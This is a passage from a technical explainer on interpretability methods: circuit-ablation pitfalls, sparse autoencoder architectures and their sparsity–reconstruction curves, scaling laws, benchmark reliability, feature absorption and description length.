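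In one test, Drori changed a pronoun task so that the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, yet about 30 nodes were enough to follow it with over 95% accuracy, while the real task needed about ten. In a second test, the correct pronoun matched the gender of the first of two people in a sentence. The search used only sentences about a man and a woman, so a circuit could succeed by reading the first name or by reversing the gender of the second. The full model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it could not have relied on the second method. Of 100 search runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of those produced circuits that were almost always wrong on same-gender sentences.

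Some nodes also changed function. One responded to questions when it was in the circuit but not when it was in the full model. A normalisation step near the output caused another problem. It rescales activations and can amplify a weak signal from a few nodes until it looks like a confident answer. Fixing the scale at the full model's values made the circuits much larger.

Gao and colleagues argued that average-value ablation is unlikely to make circuits look too small, since unusual activations should harm performance much more often than they help. But a search over thousands of nodes can find the exceptions. Drori's evidence applies less directly to the original circuits, because Drori set omitted nodes to zero after noticing that this usually gave smaller circuits. Drori later thought that average values might have been more faithful, though they would have added about 100 nodes to the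 circuit for matching a pronoun to a name. Gao and colleagues also showed that removing their circuits severely damaged performance, and acknowledged that the circuits did not pass stricter tests in which any plausible value may replace an omitted node.

Replacing activations with those from a paired prompt can also make circuits too small because it preserves information the two prompts share. One of Gao and colleagues' tasks depends on whether a variable holds a set or a string, and both prompts in a pair use the same variable name. The replacement leaves the name intact, so the part of the network that copies it seems unnecessary. In early experiments, this method gave good scores more easily than replacing activations with their averages did, but the circuits were less satisfactory.

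Drori concludes that researchers should not aim only to improve the frontier of circuit size against loss. A commenter on the post suggested ablating random or adversarially chosen subsets of the omitted nodes. This would make it harder for a circuit to score well through omissions whose effects happen to cancel out.

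## Drawing the curve for sparse autoencoders

A circuit is only as readable as its parts, and a single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. The latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can serve as the parts instead, and each latent ideally stands for one recognisable property of the text. An SAE's curve plots the number of latents in use against how accurately they reconstruct the model's activations.

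### Encoder, decoder and training loss

An SAE works in two steps. The encoder converts an activation vector x into a list z with one number per latent, and the decoder converts that list into x̂, an approximation of the original vector:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training sets the matrices W and the vectors b. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each latent is either zero or positive. Each column of W_dec is a direction, and the decoder adds up these directions, weighted by the values in z. On the word "Paris", an SAE might add 3.1 times a direction for French cities and 1.2 times a direction for capital letters, and leave every other latent at zero.

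L0 is the number of non-zero entries in z, averaged over tokens. The "Paris" token has two. The dictionary often has tens or hundreds of thousands of latents, but only the non-zero ones count toward L0.

The original training loss has the penalty form used for rule lists:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is a substitute for L0. L0 is a count, and the tiny weight changes made at each training step almost never change it, so it gives no direction for adjusting the weights. Training could lower the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every value in z and doubling every column of W_dec, so researchers usually fix the length of each column at one.

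### From one autoencoder to a curve

Each trained SAE gives one point. To get a curve, researchers train several SAEs that differ only in λ or another setting that controls sparsity. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) did this for three SAE designs on Google's Gemma 2 9B. They trained each SAE, with about 131,000 latents, on 8 billion tokens, then measured L0 and the increase in the model's loss on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens. *SAEBench* recommends covering L0 values from 20 to 200 and training baselines over the same range, because many other scores also change with L0.

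The SAEs must all read from the same place in the network, because the baseline for loss recovered varies from place to place. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) gives an example from layer 20 of Gemma-7B. An SAE for the MLP output, with an L0 of 24, added 0.018 to the loss and had a loss recovered of 88%. An SAE for the residual stream, the vector that every layer reads and adds to, had an L0 of 28. It added 0.25 to the loss, about 14 times as much, but had a higher loss recovered, 98.5%.

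The SAEs being compared must have the same dictionary width, because L0 counts only active latents. Gao and colleagues point out in their study of SAE scaling that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent per token. It would have a latent for every possible activation, and nobody would learn anything from it.

The number of training tokens should match too, though equal budgets can still favour narrow SAEs because wider ones need more tokens to converge. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the number needed grew roughly as width to the power 0.65, so an SAE four times as wide needs about 2.5 times as many tokens. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also uses the same data order and hyperparameters as its baselines, and *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) additionally starts each pair of SAEs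 from the same initial weights.

An analyst can also get a whole curve from a single SAE by replacing its encoder with a slower search algorithm. The algorithm picks the best few directions from the dictionary for each activation, and the analyst varies how many it may pick. When Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues tried this, dictionaries trained at an L0 of about 100 often beat those trained at an L0 of about 10, even when the algorithm could use only ten directions. A poor point at low L0 may therefore reflect a weak encoder, a weak dictionary, or both.

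### Shrinkage and Gated SAEs

The L1 penalty has a side effect. Suppose the right value for a latent is a, and no other latent is involved. The SAE then minimises (a − z)² + λz, and the minimum is at

z = a − λ/2

With λ = 0.4, a latent that should have the value 2 gets 1.8, and one that should have 0.5 gets 0.3. Both are still active, so the SAE loses accuracy without becoming sparser. Researchers call this shrinkage. In the Gemma-7B experiments, the sparsest ordinary SAE for layer 20 produced reconstructions about 23% too small.

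Gated SAEs use separate calculations to choose the latents and to set their values:

z = 1[W_gate(x − b_dec) + b_gate > 0] × ReLU(W_mag(x − b_dec) + b_mag)

The first factor, the gate, is one or zero and determines whether a latent is active, while the second determines its size. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate, so it no longer pulls down the values of active latents. Because a step from zero to one gives no gradient for training, the penalty uses the gate's value before the step. An extra loss term trains these values to give a reasonable reconstruction by themselves.

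The extra term means each training step takes up to 50% more compute. To compensate, Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the ordinary SAEs 50% larger dictionaries. Gated SAEs still had the better curve almost everywhere in a one-layer model, in Pythia-2.8B and in Gemma-7B, and at many sites they needed about half as many active latents for the same loss recovered. Human raters judged latents from the two kinds of SAE similarly interpretable.

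Most of the gain came from learning better directions, and only a small part came from removing shrinkage. Freezing an ordinary SAE's directions and training only a correction to the sizes of its latents removed the shrinkage but closed little of the gap.

### Thresholds and fixed counts

JumpReLU SAEs need only one encoder. Each latent has its own learned threshold θ. If the encoder's number for a latent is above θ, the latent keeps it unchanged, and otherwise the latent is zero. The training loss penalises L0 itself:

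loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

The threshold θ is hard to learn because a tiny change in it usually doesn't affect the loss on any one input, though it does affect the average loss over many inputs. Raising θ slightly turns the latent off on the few inputs where it was just above the threshold, which reduces the penalty by λ on each but adds reconstruction error. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate this effect from the inputs that fall within a narrow window around θ. At the optimum, turning off a latent that is just at its threshold would add an average of λ to the squared error. λ is therefore, as in the loan example, the largest increase in error worth accepting to remove one term.

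On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs had consistently better curves than Gated SAEs. They matched TopK SAEs and often slightly beat them. The researchers call this a mild improvement. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs also had more latents that were active on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did. Such latents tend to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary.

TopK SAEs keep the k largest activations for each token and set the rest to zero. The analyst therefore chooses L0 in advance, and training needs no sparsity penalty and only has to reduce the reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues compared designs on GPT-2-small. With 32,768 latents, TopK had lower reconstruction error than ReLU at a given L0 and was comparable to Gated. With 131,072 latents, it also raised the language model's loss less than the other designs. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026)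 compared TopK with L1 training on a toy network. TopK's error was about a tenth as large, 0.00031 at an L0 of 12.9 against 0.00309 at 14.7.

TopK uses the same number of latents for a comma as for a dense technical term. BatchTopK instead keeps the b × k largest activations across a batch of b tokens, so k becomes the average number of latents per token. An SAE in use must be able to process tokens without a batch, so after training researchers replace this rule with one threshold shared by all latents, as *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes.

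| Design | Latents that stay active | Sparsity penalty | Control over L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Those with a positive value | L1 | Indirect, through λ |
| Gated | Those that pass a separate gate | L1 on the gate | Indirect, through λ |
| JumpReLU | Those above their own threshold | L0 | Through λ or a target |
| TopK | The k largest for each token | None | Exact for each token |
| BatchTopK | The b × k largest in a batch of b tokens | None | Exact on average |

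The designs are more alike than they look in the table. A BatchTopK SAE with its final threshold is a JumpReLU SAE, and so is a Gated SAE whose two calculations share the same directions. The designs differ mainly in how they are trained, and therefore in the directions and thresholds they learn.

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) says a major drawback of JumpReLU is that reaching a chosen L0 takes a lot of trial and error. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had already tested a remedy, penalising the squared gap between the actual L0 and a target. The resulting SAEs came close to their targets and had a similar curve.

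### Scaling laws and the GPT-4 autoencoder

Gao and colleagues also measured how the curve moves as the dictionary grows. They fitted a formula for the share of variance that a TopK SAE leaves unexplained, given n latents in the dictionary and k active ones:

L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k ln k + β_n ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

For GPT-4, the fitted constants are α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, while the second depends only on k and remains however wide the SAE is. The formula gives these values:

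| Latents in the dictionary | Unexplained, k = 32 | Unexplained, k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |

At k = 32, quadrupling the dictionary width reduces the unexplained share by about two-thirds as much as quadrupling the number of active latents. On a plot of L0 against error, the wider dictionary has lower error at the same L0, but the plot doesn't show that a person has four times as many latents to interpret. Counting bits per token is one way to account for the extra latents.

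A second scaling law covers SAEs trained to get the lowest error from a fixed amount of computation. The unexplained share is about 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084), where C is that amount as a fraction of the computation used to train GPT-4. Because the exponent is small, ten times the computation removes only about 18% of the part above 0.09. Gao and colleagues suspect that some of the remaining 0.09 is unstructured noise. They also found that larger language models need wider SAEs to reach the same error.

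The largest SAE in the study had 16 million latents and trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations. At that size, many latents can die, meaning they stop activating. Up to 90% of latents died in some of the team's tests without countermeasures, and an earlier SAE with 34 million latents had only 12 million alive. To reduce this, Gao and colleagues initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. Only 7% of the 16 million latents were dead at the end of training. The reconstruction was still far from faithful, as the comparison with a model trained on a tenth of GPT-4's compute showed.

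### The leading designs in 2025 and 2026

SAEBench is the broadest comparison, with over 200 SAEs of seven designs. On Gemma-2-2B, at L0 below 100, BatchTopK had the best curve, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-annealing (which modifies the penalty) and ReLU. Between 100 and 500, most of the differences nearly disappeared, though P-annealing and ReLU still did worse.

This order contradicts the earlier result that JumpReLU equals or beats TopK. The two studies used different models and widths, and SAEBench trained on 500 million tokens instead of 8 billion, which may have been too few for the JumpReLU thresholds to settle. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) finds that studies comparing Gated and TopK SAEs also differ in how they match widths, measure fidelity and treat dead latents. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) finds JumpReLU and BatchTopK roughly equal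 on artificial data. These two are probably tied for the best curve, and the choice between them probably matters less than careful training.

Newer work has mostly kept these designs. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests ReLU, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct the activation from the first part of its dictionary alone, then from a larger part, and so on. Researchers accept some loss of fidelity from this because they hope for better latents. In *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) combine Matryoshka training with JumpReLU and a target L0 in a large public collection for Google's Gemma 3 models. They also penalize latents that are active too often, which can eliminate those active on more than 10% of tokens. They say they are now less excited about researching new SAE architectures than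 about using SAEs on real problems.

### Transcoders and crosscoders

Researchers plot transcoders on the same axes as SAEs, but the axes don't measure quite the same things for both. An SAE reproduces the vector it reads, while a transcoder reads the input to an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output. Leaving 20% of the variance unexplained is therefore a reconstruction error for an SAE and a prediction error for a transcoder, so a transcoder can be soundly compared only with other transcoders for the same layer.

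McDougall and colleagues make such a comparison for transcoders with and without a skip connection, which is a matrix that maps the input straight to the output:

ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec + W_skip x

At the same L0, the skip connection lowers unexplained variance for both ordinary transcoders and cross-layer ones, which predict the outputs of several layers. But W_skip acts on every token and L0 doesn't count it, so part of the gain comes from complexity that the graph doesn't show.

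A crosscoder is an SAE trained on several layers at once, and its L0 covers all of them. A crosscoder that spans four layers with an L0 of 150 activates fewer latents than four separate SAEs with an L0 of 50 each, which total 200. But it would appear three times as far to the right as each SAE on a graph of L0. A fair graph would plot total L0 and total error over the same four layers. The split of L0 between layers can also vary, and *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) allocates it dynamically for transcoders.

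A similar counting problem arises in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Its SAEs activate about 20 new latents per token, but the decoder also uses what remains of earlier ones. For a fair comparison, the researchers kept only the K largest values that each method's decoder uses. Their SAE lost little accuracy, while a competing method that relies on a dense prediction lost much of its accuracy.

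### Reading a published curve

Rajamanoharan and colleagues' tables for Gated SAEs give exact values for points on a curve. These are some of the points for the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma-7B. The model's loss without any SAE is 2.543. The ordinary SAEs have 196,608 latents and the Gated ones have 131,072.

| SAE | L0 | Increase in loss | Loss recovered (%) | Latents alive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
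| Ordinary | 10.4 | 1.385 | 91.87 | 92.5 |
| Ordinary | 21.3 | 0.727 | 95.73 | 99.6 |
| Ordinary | 27.8 | 0.486 | 97.15 | 88.4 |
| Ordinary | 39.1 | 0.609 | 96.43 | 35.6 |
| Ordinary | 46.4 | 0.350 | 97.95 | 99.9 |
| Ordinary | 124.8 | 0.394 | 97.69 | 12.3 |
| Gated | 8.2 | 0.657 | 96.15 | 96.5 |
| Gated | 12.3 | 0.487 | 97.14 | 97.5 |
| Gated | 15.6 | 0.393 | 97.70 | 98.0 |
| Gated | 28.0 | 0.251 | 98.53 | 98.7 |
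| Gated | 67.3 | 0.119 | 99.30 | 99.3 |
| Gated | 123.4 | 0.071 | 99.58 | 99.7 |
| Gated | 212.1 | 0.060 | 99.65 | 55.0 |

The ordinary SAE with an L0 of 27.8 raises the loss by 0.486. The Gated SAE that raises the loss by the same amount has an L0 of 12.3, or 44% as many active latents. At an L0 of about 28, the Gated SAE raises the loss by roughly half as much as the ordinary SAE.

The ordinary SAE at 27.8 dominates the one at 39.1, and the one at 46.4 dominates the one at 124.8. Using more latents should not make a reconstruction worse, so the two dominated SAEs look like failed training runs. The last column supports this. Of the 11 ordinary SAEs the paper lists for this site, the five dominated ones have at most 36% of their latents alive, and the six on the frontier have at least 88%. Comparing the ordinary SAE at 124.8 with the Gated one at 15.6 would suggest an eightfold saving, but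 most of it would come from the failed run.

Along the Gated curve, each extra active latent helps less than the one before. One more latent lowers the loss by about 0.028 between 12.3 and 15.6 active latents, by 0.003 between 28.0 and 67.3, and by about 0.0001 between 123.4 and 212.1. The last SAE has lost almost half its latents, so better training might have made the end of the curve less flat.

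Small gaps between points mean little. Three Gated SAEs trained with the same λ had L0 values from 28.0 to 29.3 and increases in loss from 0.235 to 0.251.

At an L0 of 28.0, the Gated SAE has a loss recovered of 98.53%, but it increases the model's loss by 0.251, so the geometric mean of the model's probability for the correct token falls to about 78% of its original value.

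## Testing whether a better sparse autoencoder curve means better features

People usually train SAEs to find properties that a language model represents, but an SAE's curve doesn't show whether each latent stands for such a property. *SAEBench* calls the curve "necessary but not sufficient" for evaluating SAEs. Researchers can't check the latents directly on a real language model, because nobody has a list of its true features. Instead, they test SAEs on artificial data with known features and on tasks that good features should make easier, and compare them with SAEs that have random parts.

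### Artificial data with known features

Suppose a model represents "mammal" and "pig" as two perpendicular directions of length 1. 40% of its inputs mention a pig, 40% mention another mammal, and 20% mention no mammal. A pig is also a mammal, so the activation for a pig is the sum of both directions, and the average input has 1.2 active features. *Sparse but Wrong* uses the same proportions, though not the animal example, to illustrate a proof about SAEs whose L0 is too low.

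An SAE with two latents has to describe these inputs, but it can activate only one latent at a time. Its second latent points along "pig". The table compares two possible directions for the first latent.

| Direction of the first latent | Squared error, other mammals | Squared error, pigs | Average over all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mammal" (correct) | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Halfway between "mammal" and "pig" | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |

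The correct SAE has to leave out one of the two features of every pig. Tilting the first latent halves the average error, but that latent then represents a blend of two properties. The paper proves that, for two features that sometimes occur together, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error when L0 is below the average number of active features. Training therefore moves away from the correct dictionary even when it starts there.

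The researchers observed this in an experiment with five artificial features and a true L0 of 2. They started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. Four of the features were correlated with the fifth, and the latent for each of those four picked up a component of the fifth, positive if the two features tended to occur together and negative if they tended to occur apart. For example, a latent for French poetry could pick up a negative component of a Harry Potter feature if the two topics rarely appear together.

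A larger experiment had 50 features and a true L0 of 11. An SAE trained with an L0 of 11 found all the features. One with an L0 of 18 mixed some of them, and in one with an L0 of 5 every latent was wrong. Yet at an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE that the researchers built from the true features, so an analyst who compared the two on a plot of L0 against error would discard the correct one.

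These 50 features had 100 dimensions available, whereas language models probably have far more features than dimensions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) put 3,200 features into 100 dimensions and gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and L0 (20). When some features were much more common than others, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs all explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%, so setting L0 correctly does not ensure that an SAE recovers the true features.

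The low percentages look worse than they are, because a feature that occurs once in 300,000 inputs counts as much as one that occurs in 6% of them. Almost all the features the SAEs found were common ones, and the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences in this data. But in a second test, where every feature was equally common, the same three designs recovered almost none of the features while explaining about 67% of the variance, whereas TopK recovered 99.9% of the features.

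*SynthSAEBench* adds hierarchy and correlation to its 16,384 artificial features. On this benchmark, Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before picking the next, reconstructed best but matched the features poorly. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, Matching Pursuit's reconstruction improved while its match to the features got worse. A more flexible encoder can evidently exploit accidental overlaps between features to improve reconstruction.

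### Looking for a suitable L0

Mixing leaves a trace that an analyst can measure without knowing the true features. If two latents both contain a piece of a third feature, their directions become more alike. *Sparse but Wrong* therefore trains SAEs at a range of L0 values and computes for each

c = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs of latents

where dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i. In the experiment with 50 features, c was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

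On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, c rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 near 200 were the best at detecting labelled concepts from a few latents. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so their latents may be more mixed than their users think.

The researchers present c as one signal among several. On one layer of Gemma, it hardly changed over a wide range of L0 values, so it is better at ruling out a low L0 than at finding the best one. There may also be no single best L0, since some of the Gemma SAE's latents seemed purer at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others seemed more mixed. c also relies on the assumption that true features are nearly perpendicular, which nobody can check directly.

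An L0 of 200 also has a drawback, since a reader faces ten times as many active latents per token as with an L0 of 20. Starting with a low L0 and raising it later is a risky compromise. In the artificial data, an SAE that began training at an L0 of 2 and ended at the correct 11 never fully recovered, while one that began at 20 did.

### Downstream tasks

*SAEBench* scores SAEs on several tasks besides reconstruction. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked most of these scores by running each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. The last column of the table gives the smallest difference between two single runs that is unlikely to be noise. All the scores normally lie between 0 and 1.

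| Measure | What it tests | L0 that suits it | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can predict from a short description when a latent is active | Low | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing | Whether a single latent can detect a labelled concept | Moderate | 0.035 |
| RAVEL | Whether swapping latents changes one fact (Paris is in Japan) but not related ones (Parisians speak French) | High | 0.004 |
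| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether deleting 10 latents removes a bias from a classifier | Moderate | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether deleting 50 latents for one class harms only that class's classifier | High | 0.083 |
| Absorption | Whether a general latent goes silent on specific cases | High | Not tested |

As L0 rises, reconstruction improves, RAVEL and TPP scores improve, and absorption becomes rarer, but automated interpretability scores tend to get worse. Wider SAEs tend to score better on both reconstruction and automated interpretability, but for most designs, absorption and SCR get worse with width.

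The ranking of designs also changes. Between L0 values of 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs did best on sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and absorption, although TopK and BatchTopK had better curves. ReLU SAEs scored worse on most measures, but above an L0 of 200 they had the best sparse-probing scores.

Two of the five Matryoshka wins, those on SCR and TPP, are now weak evidence of better features. Chanin found that scores on both measures fell during training when the test deleted 500 latents, which would mean that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. On artificial data, SCR with 10 deletions gave a perfect SAE a lower score than 11 of 35 trained ones, and TPP with 10 deletions was unrelated to how well the SAE's directions matched the true features. Chanin recommends against using either measure. The most reliable measure in the audit was a version of sparse probing that used 113 datasets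 instead of five.

Those datasets come from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), who tested whether SAEs help with the practical task of training a classifier on a language model's activations. Each classifier answers a yes–no question about the text, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. For each dataset, they picked the latents that differed most between the two answers and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared the results with those of five ordinary methods applied to the raw activations.

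The researchers chose the best method for each dataset using separate validation data, because choosing by test score would have favoured whichever group had more methods. They then checked whether including SAE classifiers among the options raised the test score. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE classifier was the best on validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE classifiers slightly lowered the average test score. Including them also brought no overall gain when there were few examples or the classes were unbalanced. For wrong labels, and for test data that differed in kind from the training data, the researchers compared one SAE classifier directly with logistic regression on raw activations and again found no advantage for the SAE.

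One latent seemed to represent living rooms in general but depended on the language. It detected the English phrase "living room" almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99 (the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one). On French translations its AUC was 0.64, and it did not activate on the French phrase itself.

Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024, a period in which the curves improved a great deal. Newer designs had slightly higher probing scores, but the trend was not statistically significant. This is the most direct evidence that improving the curve may bring little practical benefit. The researchers caution that even a perfect set of features might help only a little with classification, where ordinary methods are already strong. SAEs still seem to have room to improve, however.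 On the artificial data in *SynthSAEBench*, logistic regression detected the true features with an F1 score of 0.97, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms, while the best SAE reached about 0.88.

### Feature absorption

In the pig example, the SAE can do even better if both latents can change. The first latent can point along "mammal" and be active only for mammals other than pigs, while the second points along the sum of "mammal" and "pig" and is active only for pigs. Every reconstruction is then perfect, and no input needs more than one latent.

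| Dictionary | L0 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Separate latents for "mammal" and "pig", both active on pigs | 1.2 | 0 |
| "Mammal except pigs" and "pig, including its mammal part" | 0.8 | 0 |

The second dictionary dominates the first on the curve, even though its "mammal" latent misses half of all mammals. Researchers call this feature absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed part of the general one. It can happen whenever one property implies another. A sparsity penalty favors absorption because one active latent can then represent both properties. A fixed limit on active latents, such as TopK's, favors it because the SAE can use the freed slot to represent something else. Unlike the mixing in the first example, absorption is advantageous even when L0 is high enough for the correct dictionary.

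*SAEBench* measures absorption with spelling, where the right answer is easy to check. A latent for words that start with S might be active on 95% of them but inactive on an arbitrary 5%, where more specific latents are active instead. Someone who used this latent as a detector would miss those words without warning. A description written from the inputs where the latent is active wouldn't mention the exceptions, so an absorbed latent can still get a good interpretability score.

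### Random baselines

If a test measures whether an SAE has learned real features, an SAE that can't learn them should fail it. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with some weights fixed at random values or kept close to them. One baseline had a frozen decoder, so its latents pointed in random directions. Another had a frozen encoder, so random weights largely determined which inputs activated each latent. A third, "soft-frozen" baseline let training change each latent's direction but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or above.

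The soft-frozen SAEs performed nearly as well as fully trained ones. On Gemma, they explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the fully trained SAEs, scored 0.88 rather than 0.90 for interpretability, and did at least as well on RAVEL. The paper concludes that current measures aren't enough to confirm that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

But a cosine similarity of 0.8 still allows a latent to turn by up to 37 degrees, which is enough to reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. A soft-frozen latent can therefore learn a good deal, so its high scores are weaker evidence against the tests than they first appear.

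The fully frozen baselines are more informative, although each freezes only one half of the SAE and trains the other. They explained only 58–60% of the variance, and their RAVEL scores were around 0.6, compared with 0.72–0.74 for fully trained SAEs. Reconstruction and RAVEL therefore distinguish these SAEs from fully trained ones. Sparse probing with five datasets was much worse at distinguishing them. At an L0 of 225, the SAE with random directions scored 0.70, the same as the fully trained one. With more than 70,000 latents to choose from, some will match a given concept by chance.

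### The geometry each design assumes

A curve averages over everything in the activations, so it can't show that a design misses one kind of concept altogether. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, Kempner Institute at Harvard, 2025) shows which kinds of concept each design can represent.

In a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, a latent is active on one side of a flat boundary. This suits a concept that a single flat boundary can separate from everything else. Suppose the activations for small, medium and large towns lie in that order along a line. A latent can be active for only the small towns or only the large ones, but any latent that is active for the medium towns is also active for one of the other groups.

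In a TopK SAE, a latent is active when its direction matches the input better than most other latents' directions do, so the design relies on each concept occupying its own range of angles. TopK also activates the same number of latents, k, for every input, which is a poor fit when some concepts need one dimension and others need many. In experiments on artificial clusters, TopK's error was high for concepts with more dimensions than k. ReLU and JumpReLU adapted better to differences in dimension, but had low F1 scores on a concept that was not linearly separable from the others.

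Hindupur and colleagues designed an alternative, SpaDE, in which each latent responds to the distance between the activation and a learned prototype. The number of active latents varies with the input. SpaDE handled both kinds of artificial data well and gave more specific latents on a small language model and an image model. Its designers chose these tests to expose the weaknesses that SpaDE fixes, and they have not shown the same advantage on a large language model. They also doubt that any one design is best for all data. An analyst who can't find an expected concept with one SAE could reasonably try another design before concluding that the model lacks the concept.

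### Fair comparisons and repairs

The curve is still more precise than most of the other measures. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each and scored them on 34 measures. Only seven measures reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those were reconstruction measures. On several of the others, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs.

Curves are therefore fairest for comparing SAEs of the same design that differ in a training setting, at L0 values that are not too low. When L0 is too low, a better score may mean that the latents mix features more. Comparisons between designs are riskier, as the Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit results show, and need at least one test of the latents themselves. RAVEL and sparse probing on the 113 datasets are the best candidates so far.

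Some repairs change the training loss. Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on the sum of the reconstruction errors at two values of k, so that one SAE works well over a range of L0 values. Drawing a curve then takes less compute, but if the smaller k is too low, the loss at that k still rewards the SAE for mixing features.

Matryoshka SAEs address absorption more directly. Their training loss is

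loss = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone and the sum runs over several values of m. Suppose the first part of the pig dictionary contains only the "mammal" latent. If that latent is silent on pigs, the first part's average error is 0.8, and if it is active on all mammals, the error is 0.4. The full dictionary can reconstruct everything in both cases, so the total loss favours the general latent. The repair is incomplete, because tilting that latent partway towards "pig" would cut the first part's error further, to about 0.15. A part with too few latents has the same incentive to mix features as an SAE with too low an L0.

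Matryoshka SAEs have clearly reduced absorption. *SAEBench* found that on Gemma-2-2B, their absorption scores got only slightly worse as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while every other design's scores worsened more. The evidence that they find more of the true features is mixed. They did best on the artificial data in *SynthSAEBench*, but on the artificial data used by Korznikov and colleagues, they recovered no more features than BatchTopK or JumpReLU and far fewer than TopK.

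## Measuring explanations in bits: description length

L0 doesn't account for the size of the dictionary, and it rewards absorption. Description length is a broader measure. It is the number of bits needed to send an explanation to someone under an agreed code. If the explanation is inaccurate, corrections must be sent too, and their length in bits measures its infidelity.

### The two-part message

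Suppose the bank's analyst has to tell a colleague, who already has the applications, what the network decided on each one. The analyst could send the decisions themselves, at one bit each if the network approves half the applications. Alternatively, the analyst could send a rule list and then a record of where the list is wrong. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) gives the standard formula for the length of such a message:

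total length = L(M) + L(X | M)

M is the explanation and X is the data (here, the network's decisions). L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the explanation, and L(X | M) is the number needed to describe the data to someone who already has M. The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, is to choose the M with the smallest total, L(M) + L(X | M).

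The calculation needs a code for rules. Suppose each rule has two conditions, and each condition names one of 32 facts about the applicant (5 bits), one of 256 thresholds (8 bits), and a direction, above or below (1 bit). Two more bits give the rule's verdict and whether another rule follows, so a rule takes 30 bits. If disagreements fall at random, the number of bits the corrections take per application is the entropy of the disagreement rate. The lowest total in each column is in bold.

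| Message | Bits for the rules | Total, 100 applications | Total, 1,000 | Total, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 0 | **100** | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| A (1 rule) | 30 | 118 | 911 | 8,843 |
| B (4 rules) | 120 | 200 | 915 | 8,070 |
| C (5 rules) | 150 | 233 | 977 | 8,418 |
| D (10 rules) | 300 | 329 | **586** | 3,164 |
| E (20 rules) | 600 | 624 | 842 | **3,023** |

With 100 applications, no rule list saves as many bits as it takes to describe. D is best at 1,000 applications, and E becomes better than D at about 6,800. B is never best, because the total is still a weighted sum and B is an unsupported point.

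Measuring in bits therefore still requires an exchange rate between complexity and error, but the number of applications sets it instead of λ. This makes sense for someone who is actually transmitting decisions. It is less natural for someone who wants to understand the network, which is the same whether it has processed 1,000 applications or 10,000.

*Excess Description Length* also describes prequential coding, which doesn't need a code for rules. The sender and receiver start with the same learning algorithm. The sender transmits the decisions one at a time, and both sides keep retraining on those already sent, so later decisions become more predictable and take fewer bits. This suits neural networks, whose parameter counts are a poor measure of their effective complexity. But the receiver then has another trained model instead of an explanation.

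### The shortest program

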